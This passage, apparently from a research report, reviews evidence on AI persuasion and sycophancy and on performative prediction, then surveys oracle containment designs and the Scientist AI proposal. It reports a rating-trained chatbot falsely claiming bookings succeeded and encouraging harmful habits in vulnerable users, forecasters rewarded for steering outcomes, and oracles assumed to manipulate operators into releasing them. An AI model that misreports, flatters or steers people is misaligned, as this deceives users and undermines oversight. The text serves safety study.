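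The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote almost 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human typist, the claims fell to about 12, and the AI systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. This blurs the line between persuasion and manipulation, because persuasion is supposed to offer reasons that people can examine, and hardly anyone can examine 37 claims in a 15-minute conversation, even if all of them are true.

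When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting change of 1.9 points is small for any one person, though it could matter in a close vote. A single conversation therefore looks like a weak means of long-term control.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the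 two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and not significant in either. Factual information worked best for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so much of it came from getting people to act on a view they already held.

Surveys of opinion are therefore a poor measure of control over behaviour, and even the behaviour that was measured took little effort, since signing a petition takes a minute. In a separate experiment with a £1 bonus, AI raised donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These results don't establish that a chatbot could get an engineer to override a safety procedure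 with colleagues watching and a career at risk. The participants were also paid volunteers, who gave the AI more attention than most people would give an unsolicited message.

The most important limitation of these experiments is that they measured how AI can change people's opinions when instructed to persuade, while the worry about advisers is that they might steer people without being told to. Evidence on whether they do has to come from how developers train them and from ordinary use.

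### Training on approval

A developer who wants a helpful adviser may train it on users' ratings, which rewards it for pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and after training the chatbot often reported that the booking had succeeded.

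In another scenario, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. When the researchers used another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but began to talk users out of booking at all, with remarks about the weather at the destination. This is steering in the strict sense, because the remarks served only to avoid a bad rating.

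No real person took part in those experiments, but a milder version of the behaviour soon appeared in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and that this had probably amplified the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial had liked it.

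The general name for this behaviour is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic version were about one point surer that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers as better. The experiment measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised, but it suggests that users' approval can reward advice that makes their judgement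 worse.

Ordinary conversations show a similar pattern. Sharma and co-authors used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076 per cent of them (about 1 in 1,300), most often because Claude confirmed what the user already believed. They found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent, and signs that the user had acted in ways their own values did not support in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

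Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as likely lower bounds, because people do not always return to a chatbot to report what happened next. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This evidence is the closest to the worry about advisers, because nobody had told the system to persuade anyone. But it is observational, so it cannot establish how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs without the chatbot.

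Two studies from late 2026 complicate the idea that sycophancy comes from training on people's approval. Developers usually train a language model first on large amounts of text, then on example conversations, and then on people's preferences between alternative replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

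*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore good advice.

Both results are evidence against the view that people's taste for flattery explains most sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about the danger that Williams and co-authors demonstrated, because neither study repeatedly trained a model on its own users' reactions. Leaving users' ratings out of training would therefore remove one incentive to steer people, but the adviser might still agree with them too readily, since it can learn to do this from example conversations.

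Telling an adviser about its user can also make it agree with the user when it shouldn't. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. An operator can leave the profile out without retraining the model, but then the advice is no longer personalised. In the British trial, people given personalised advice were slightly more likely to follow it than people given generic advice, and they reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up.

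## Predictions that change what they predict, and answers designed not to steer

A forecast can influence events even if it recommends nothing and nobody built it to persuade. If a trusted newspaper reports that a bank is likely to run out of cash, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may run out of cash as a result. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it describes once people read it. Forecasts of prices, elections, traffic and electricity demand are often performative because those outcomes depend on what people do, and some of those people have read the forecast, whereas weather forecasts are barely performative because rain does not depend on the weather report.

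### Whether a public forecast can be correct

A self-consistent prediction is one that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, writes the condition as

P(B | A, answer = p) = p,

where B is the event in question, A is everything else the forecaster takes as given, and p is the announced probability. The left side is the probability of the event once people have heard p. Suppose a candidate would win 45 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that publishing a figure of x per cent produces a vote of 30 + 0.4x per cent, because some voters like to back a likely winner. Publishing 45 then produces a vote of 48 per cent, so a figure that was correct in private is wrong in public. Publishing 50 produces exactly 50.

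The economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public forecasts of this kind were impossible. Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, proved that they can exist. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their result using a reaction function R. If forecasters announce a value P, the actual value is R(P), so a correct public prediction is a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. Such a value exists if the quantity stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

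The reason is simplest for a single probability. If the announced probability is 0, the true probability must be at or above it, and if the announced probability is 1, the true probability must be at or below it. So if the true probability never jumps as the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

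Without continuity, there may be no correct answer to announce. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a man called Bob who defies any forecast he sees. If the forecast gives him less than a 50 per cent chance of doing something, he does it, and otherwise he refuses. The true probability jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 50 per cent, so it never equals the forecast. A machine that predicts Bob with 99 per cent accuracy when he hasn't seen its forecast will therefore fail once he sees it. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, notes that a simple device could behave the same way, so the difficulty does not depend on free will.

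An ordinary maintenance rule can have the same effect. Suppose that a pump has a 90 per cent chance of failing this month without a repair and a 1 per cent chance with one, and that engineers repair it whenever the forecast exceeds 20 per cent. Any forecast above 20 per cent then lowers the chance of failure to 1 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. No forecast matches the chance of failure that results from it, although a forecast of 90 per cent would still be useful because it would prompt the repair.

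Even when a correct public prediction exists, forecasters may never find it. Palacio-Vera points out that they would have to know R, which depends on how much the public will believe them, and that each level of trust has its own correct prediction. How people respond to one another also matters. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. In a group that is almost entirely trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible, because announcing it creates the outcome.

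Computer scientists took up this subject under the name "performative prediction" in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and co-authors studied machine-learning models that change the data they are supposed to predict. They distinguished two standards for such models. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model gets the best score when its influence on the data is taken into account. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to forecasts and showed that "stable" means the same as "self-consistent" when a strictly proper scoring rule grades the forecast. An optimal forecast is usually not self-consistent, so a forecaster trying to maximize its score has an incentive to steer the outcome.

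### Several correct answers, several futures

For an AI adviser, having more than one self-consistent answer may be worse than having none. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money she raises and how hard everyone works. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that figure correct, but 0.8 is unstable. If people hear a figure slightly below 0.8, the true chance falls lower still, and repeated corrections lead down to 0.1. If they hear a figure slightly above it, the corrections lead up to 0.9.

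All three answers are honest and accurate, so instructing the AI to be accurate does not settle which one it should give. Its choice largely determines whether the company survives, even though the founder asked only for information about her future and gave the AI no basis for choosing.

A widely trusted oracle could have the same power over the stock market. As Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forecast that prices will rise leads people to buy, and a forecast that prices will fall leads them to sell. One could tell the oracle to choose whichever correct answer is better for humanity. But this would require giving a machine good goals, which people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

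### When accuracy rewards steering

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by the researcher Abram Demski, is a well-known illustration of the worry. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes it as a story about a forecasting system that is ostensibly meant to be as accurate as possible but ends up interfering with the world. Its stock forecasts come true because people trust them, and it may also nudge the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The story shows how this could happen, but whether it would happen depends on how developers score and train the system.

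When a forecast is scored by squared error, part of the expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of the outcome. This part shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster whose report can change p may therefore lower its expected penalty by moving p toward 0 or 1, even if the report is somewhat less accurate as a result.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a bank run in which the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Applying squared error to their formula gives the following penalties.

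| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability about 95 per cent. Among the self-consistent answers, 0.1 and 0.9 carry the same penalty, although the bank will probably survive after the first and collapse after the second. With a different formula, announcing that there will be no run might get the best score. The score does not reflect whether a run would be good or bad for anyone in either case.

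Steering can improve a forecaster's score even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose that forecast is 0.875, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 points. The forecaster then scores best by forecasting 1, which raises the true probability from 0.875 to 0.9 and overstates it by 10 percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. They also proved that the error is limited by how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, the error is at most half the strength of that effect, which is why an effect of one-fifth allowed an error of up to 10 percentage points. So a forecast that hardly anyone acts on is little cause for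 concern. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring report as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. But these rules penalise the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near two-thirds and a few cents for the same error near one-half. They also still favour the highest or lowest self-consistent answer over those in between. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

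The training method matters as much as the score. One common method compares each forecast with what happened and moves the next forecast towards it. This treats the outcome as given, so it does not reward the model for changing it. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that under suitable conditions such training settles on a self-consistent answer, which can differ depending on the starting point. In the founder's case, training would drift down to 0.1 if it began at 0.7 and up to 0.9 if it began at 0.85. The result is still arbitrary, but the system has not selected it for an advantage.

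Other methods, including some forms of reinforcement learning, try out many reports and reinforce those that score best. These methods reward influence, because a report that makes the outcome easier to predict earns a higher score. Two systems with the same scoring rule may therefore behave differently, and knowing only that developers trained a forecaster for accuracy is not enough to tell whether it has an incentive to steer the outcome.

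Experiments with small models show that such an incentive can easily appear. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a system's score but the training method does not lead the system to learn it. In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Under ordinary training, the program did not learn to exploit this and predicted zero as intended.

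The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to give worse predictions that made their later tasks easier. The definition of accuracy had not changed, but the added selection favoured learners whose earlier answers had happened to have this effect.

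Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service that learned to predict which articles users would click on. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Population-based training improved accuracy, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way changed interests more only if their accuracy was above about 60 per cent, which suggests that a system has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its own influence.

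To fix this, the researchers rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, another got the benefit. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation. That simulation was a toy model, and its designers assumed that recommendations change people. It is therefore good evidence that a change in training can reveal a hidden incentive, but weak evidence about how strongly real news services act on such an incentive.

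A myopic forecaster may solve only part of this problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system as making each answer as accurate as possible, rather than choosing early answers to make later ones easier. This would rule out the behaviour in the random-number test. It would not necessarily protect the bank, because announcing that a run is certain improves the score of that same forecast. To remove the incentive entirely, developers would need training that ignores the effects of the system's deployed answers.

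A forecaster can also steer through advice about which action to take. An operator might ask how likely a blackout is if engineers repair line A first and how likely if they repair line B first, then choose the safer option. Nobody learns whether the forecast for the other option was right. A forecaster can exploit this by making the most predictable option look best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the difficulty to a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that a decision maker could not rely on such forecasts to find the best action.

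One known solution is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, so that each forecast might be tested. In a power grid, this would mean occasionally taking an action that everyone expects to be worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes a zero-sum competition between several forecasters, where one gains only what the others lose. An outcome that is easier for all of them to predict gives none of them an advantage, so they are not rewarded for making the world more predictable. This requires forecasters that compete rather than cooperate.

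### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Developers could change when the oracle receives its score instead of changing the score itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks only reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it and give it the maximum reward. They assume that the box itself is perfect, so the oracle can influence the world only through its answers.

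A counterfactual oracle receives a reward only on the occasions when nobody reads its answer. Each time someone asks it a question, a random process decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure, E. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read its answer. If there is an erasure, nobody sees the answer. An automated system waits to find out what happens, compares this with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle accordingly. The reward is

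R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity people want to know, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The term I_E equals 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying by I_E makes the reward zero whenever people read the answer, so their reactions cannot affect the reward. The reward can be more than zero only when nobody has read the answer, and in that case the answer cannot have changed F. The scoring rule's usual guarantee therefore holds again, and the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that there was an erasure (the first E means "expected value"). The oracle does not know whether people will read a particular answer, so it has to give the same answer in either case.

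Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the announced figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8

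once the oracle had announced 6. Announcing 7.8 would not have been right either, because the profit would then have been 8.88. The self-consistent forecast is the value of p for which p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which is 10.5.

The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, so it had learned exactly what the design rewards. Its error on published predictions did not fall to zero, because each company's actual profit was 30 per cent higher than the published figure. The experiment shows that a simple learner can be trained in this way and that making it safe reduces its accuracy. It does not test the design on a system that could manipulate anyone, because a network with one hidden layer cannot manipulate people.

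The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only when its answer is hidden, so if operators hide 1 answer in 100, they have to ask about 100 questions for each training example. The automated system must find out the true outcome without being open to manipulation itself. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. But the answers can be as long as the operators like, and operators can ask several questions at once.

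Operators also have to accept the loss of an erased answer. If they put the same question to another oracle, the first oracle's reward will depend on a world in which people have read the other's answer. Rubi and Johannes consider this a serious weakness, because people who want an answer are likely to rephrase the question and ask again. They also imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores its own influence but takes account of the other's published forecast, so together they may settle on a self-fulfilling price. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* makes the related point that this can happen even if a forecaster doesn't know itself in detail.

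Rubi and Johannes suggest that an oracle would be safer if it predicted a world without oracles. But nobody knows how to train a system to do this, since there is no such world to check the answers against. Such a world would also differ from the real one in ways that make the predictions less useful. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the counterfactual into the system's model of the world instead of its rewards. The system works out what would be best in a world that differs from the real one in a specified way, then gives that output in the real world. This avoids having to hide answers, but it relies on designers specifying the altered world correctly.

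### Limiting how much an answer can contain

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of approved answers, which in the simplest case are yes and no. Its operators remove any answer that might lead people to release it, so it cannot give one no matter how much reward it would earn. Unlike the counterfactual design, which removes the oracle's reason to manipulate people, this design removes most of its means of doing so.

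The list has to be short enough for operators to judge every answer on it, but combining several answers can defeat this safeguard. A 5-bit answer can take 2⁵ = 32 forms, and operators might check all 32 and find each of them harmless. If they then need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. Together, the two answers form one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible messages, which nobody has checked. For example, the words "open" and "floodgate" are harmless on separate lists, but together they make an instruction.

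Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each answer to be checked and its reward settled before the next oracle runs. This works only for questions that divide into parts that people can verify separately. Likewise, an oracle that answers several questions must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together.

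Even short answers can have performative effects. People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before its reward is settled, and even one bit can start a bank run. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, naming a company may attract enough buyers to make the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The answer may still affect how much the winning company's shares rise, as long as it doesn't change which company wins.

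The design does allow questions that a counterfactual oracle could not easily answer. To find out which research project deserves funding, an organisation could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judges need not define "better" in advance. However, this rewards the oracle for outcomes in the world, so the oracle is an agent in the report's terms, and its safety depends entirely on the list.

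### Reporting a range instead of choosing

Heitzig raises a more basic objection to the counterfactual design. The design predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer, so its prediction can be wrong when someone does read it and the outcome depends on what that reader believes. For example, an investor hears that a company will earn 6. That is what the company would have earned without the announcement, but it will actually earn 7.8.

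This objection is strong when readers want to know what will happen, but weaker when they want to know whether to intervene. For the pump, the unread answer of 90 per cent is the useful one, because it predicts what will happen if engineers do nothing. Such a forecast is meant to influence what people do. Krueger and colleagues similarly observe that a good collision alarm makes its own warnings false, and that drivers are better off for it.

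Heitzig agrees that influence is usually the point of asking an oracle, and so proposes to keep the influence but remove the oracle's freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a rule that people fixed in advance selects the set.

A simple rule would require the true probability to lie inside the set after people hear it, but more than one set can pass. In the founder's case, the set containing only 0.1 passes, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so someone would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes, but it gives her no information. The rule also does not account for the possibility that people may act only on the part of an answer they find most convincing.

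Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter condition. For a reported set C, let f(C) be the probability of the event once people have heard C. A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The oracle reports the smallest set of probabilities that meets two conditions. Whichever part of the set people act on, the resulting probability must be in the set, and every probability in the set must result from acting on some part of it. A part can also be the whole set or the empty set, which stands for giving no answer.

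The oracle can build the set in steps. It first estimates what would happen if it gave no answer, and puts that probability in the set. It then estimates what would happen if people heard that number, and adds the result. At each further step, it estimates how people would react to each part of the set so far, and adds any new probabilities. The set can only grow, and the oracle stops when no part of it leads to a new probability.

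In the pump example, the probability of failure without an answer is 90 per cent, so 0.9 goes into the set. If the engineers hear 0.9, they repair the pump, which reduces the probability to 1 per cent, so 0.01 goes in as well. If they hear only 0.01, they leave the pump alone, and the probability is 0.9 again. If they would repair it on hearing both numbers, the probability is 0.01 again. No new numbers appear, so the oracle reports 0.01 and 0.9, which are self-consistent as a pair although no single number was.

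A smallest set always exists because enlarging a set removes nothing from it, so a larger set leads to at least as many reactions. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest fixed point for any rule with this property. Unlike the 1954 proofs, the theorem does not require reactions to be continuous. If the question is not performative, every reaction is the same and the oracle reports one number.

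Computing the set is harder than proving that it exists, because the steps may approach a number forever without reaching it. Heitzig includes such limits in the answer, and the steps then lead to the right set if reactions are continuous. To guarantee that the calculation stops, the oracle can round the ends of a range outwards to a fixed number of decimal places. This may make the range slightly too wide, but never too narrow.

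An even simpler result holds if the oracle has to report an unbroken range and reactions meet three conditions. A small change in an announced number must not make the outcome jump, and a higher number must never lead to a lower outcome. Announcing a range must never lead to an outcome outside the range of outcomes that its numbers would produce if announced individually. The answer then runs from what would happen without a forecast to the self-consistent value that people would reach by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the corrections run from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and approach 10.5. If its investors' reactions to ranges meet the last condition, the oracle reports "6 to 10.5".

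A range doesn't give the reader a single figure to act on. An engineer who reads "between 1 and 90 per cent" still doesn't know whether to repair the pump, although the prediction of what would happen if no one read the answer, 90 per cent, would have made the decision easy. The range also leaves out which reaction leads to which outcome. An oracle that reported the outcome of each reaction, 90 per cent without a repair and 1 per cent with one, would be more useful here, but this is practical only when there are few possible reactions.

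The founder's case shows another drawback. Heitzig assumes that the founder would have a 0.4 chance of success without an answer and that she finds ambiguity unsettling. Corrections from 0.4 lead down towards 0.1, so the smallest set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because the rule started from a pessimistic baseline, so the founder never learns that a confident forecast would also have come true.

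Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that includes every self-consistent number from the start. For the founder, this gives a range from 0.10 to 0.90. The range favours no particular future, but it gives her little information, and hearing it would leave her chance of success at about 0.41. Designers have to choose between the versions in advance and decide whether the answer must be an unbroken range. They make the choice instead of the oracle, and it can still affect which futures come about, but people can inspect and debate a written rule before anyone asks a question.

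The rule also depends on the oracle's estimates of how people would react to answers it never gives. Only the estimate for the answer it gives can be checked against what happens, so errors in the others may go unnoticed. A system that misjudged or misreported those reactions could still change the set without breaking the rule. Heitzig suggests using a trained network to estimate the reactions and separate, ordinary code to select the set. The network's training would then have to reward only accuracy, not the effects of the chosen answer.

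## Whether a predictor can be built without aims of its own

The designers of counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles assume that a system may have aims, and they try to stop it from pursuing them through its answers. A more ambitious approach is to train a predictor that never acquires aims. One detailed proposal is the Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made a formal case that such a predictor would be safe.

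### What makes a system an agent

In the original proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, contrasts a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

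Bengio and co-authors argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, so removing any one would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of an AI. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and, as a further precaution, limit the affordances. But an adviser always has some affordances, because people act on its answers. The case for the Scientist AI therefore rests mainly on its lack of goals.

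Goal-directedness is also the hardest component to identify. A chess engine is goal-directed, but a program trained only to estimate how likely an X-ray is to show a fracture is not. If the program's developers make missed fractures count double in training, it has a preference in this sense, but nothing like a plan.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that does not require knowing a system's goals beforehand. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The paper's example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so going right succeeds 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30 per cent. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse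 learns this, it will go left instead. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly, by contrast, will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

The test gives a less obvious result for a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues treat neural networks the same way. A network with frozen parameters generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different network in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Someone who wants an adviser without aims should therefore examine both the finished system and what its training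 responded to.

In this simple form, the test can also classify a system that only forecasts as an agent. If share prices began to react more strongly to announced forecasts, an honest forecast that allowed for its own influence would change too. A system's sensitivity to its own effects is therefore evidence of agency but does not prove that the system wants anything.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One common method checks how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal. But behaviour usually fits more than one goal. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted to win, to win by a wide margin or to finish quickly. In a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one wandering about.

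Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, because the networks were toys and researchers have better methods than reading raw parameters. The point about tennis is more general, and would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to certify a finished predictor by measuring its goals.

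Rajcic and Søgaard's objection was not about the Scientist AI, whose safety case largely avoids it. The safety case restricts how developers train the predictor and defines a dangerous predictor by the harm that using it would cause, so nobody has to work out what aims the predictor has.

### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

A language model becomes more likely to produce the claim that the Earth is flat if that claim appears on thousands of pages of its training text. Much of the training text comes from people trying to persuade, sell or impress, and the model learns the patterns in their writing too.

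The first step in building a Scientist AI is to rewrite the training text so that every record is true, which LawZero calls contextualisation. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true whatever the Earth's shape. Only direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proved statements count as plain facts, and by default everything else is recorded as something someone said. More pages claiming that the Earth is flat then mainly teach the predictor about the people who write them.

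The predictor must still learn what is true, not just who said what. So for each record of the form "A wrote X", training has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations, along with others such as A's wish to sell something. Nobody observes directly whether X is true, so the predictor has to infer it as a latent variable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer's brochure promises that a pump will last 20 years, and that the predictor initially gives this a 30 per cent chance. Suppose also that the manufacturer would print the promise 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. After reading the brochure, the predictor should give the promise a probability of

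0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39 per cent.

A thousand copies of a pump manufacturer's brochure would add almost no evidence beyond the first, since the manufacturer printed them all for the same reason. An operator can ask the predictor how likely the pump is to last 20 years and get an answer about the pump rather than an imitation of the brochure.

Developers train the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given all the recorded evidence. The posterior averages the predictions of every theory that could explain the data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. If two equally good theories give a dam a 2 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of leaking, the predictor should answer 21 per cent. Ordinary training can produce a predictor that uses one theory and ignores the other, which is dangerous if it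 uses the one with the lower estimate.

Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the evidence and not on what the answers might achieve. It can still be wrong, because nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions about the real world, so a neural network has to approximate it. In their original proposal, they compare the search for good theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. More computing power helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find every good theory.

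A second trained component, the Explainer, helps with hard questions by proposing intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Fornasiere and co-authors, who call the Explainer a generator and the predictor an estimator, argue that the generator can safely produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator evaluates them neutrally.

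### Training that ignores what answers bring about

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the safety case, attributes the unintended goals of language models to imitation and reward, since a model might pick up human drives from the text it imitates and learn from reward to seek approval. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes training a model to please people as training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

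The experiments on user ratings and sycophancy partly support this account. They also suggest that leaving out the reward stage would not be enough, so LawZero has good reason to change how a model learns from text as well.

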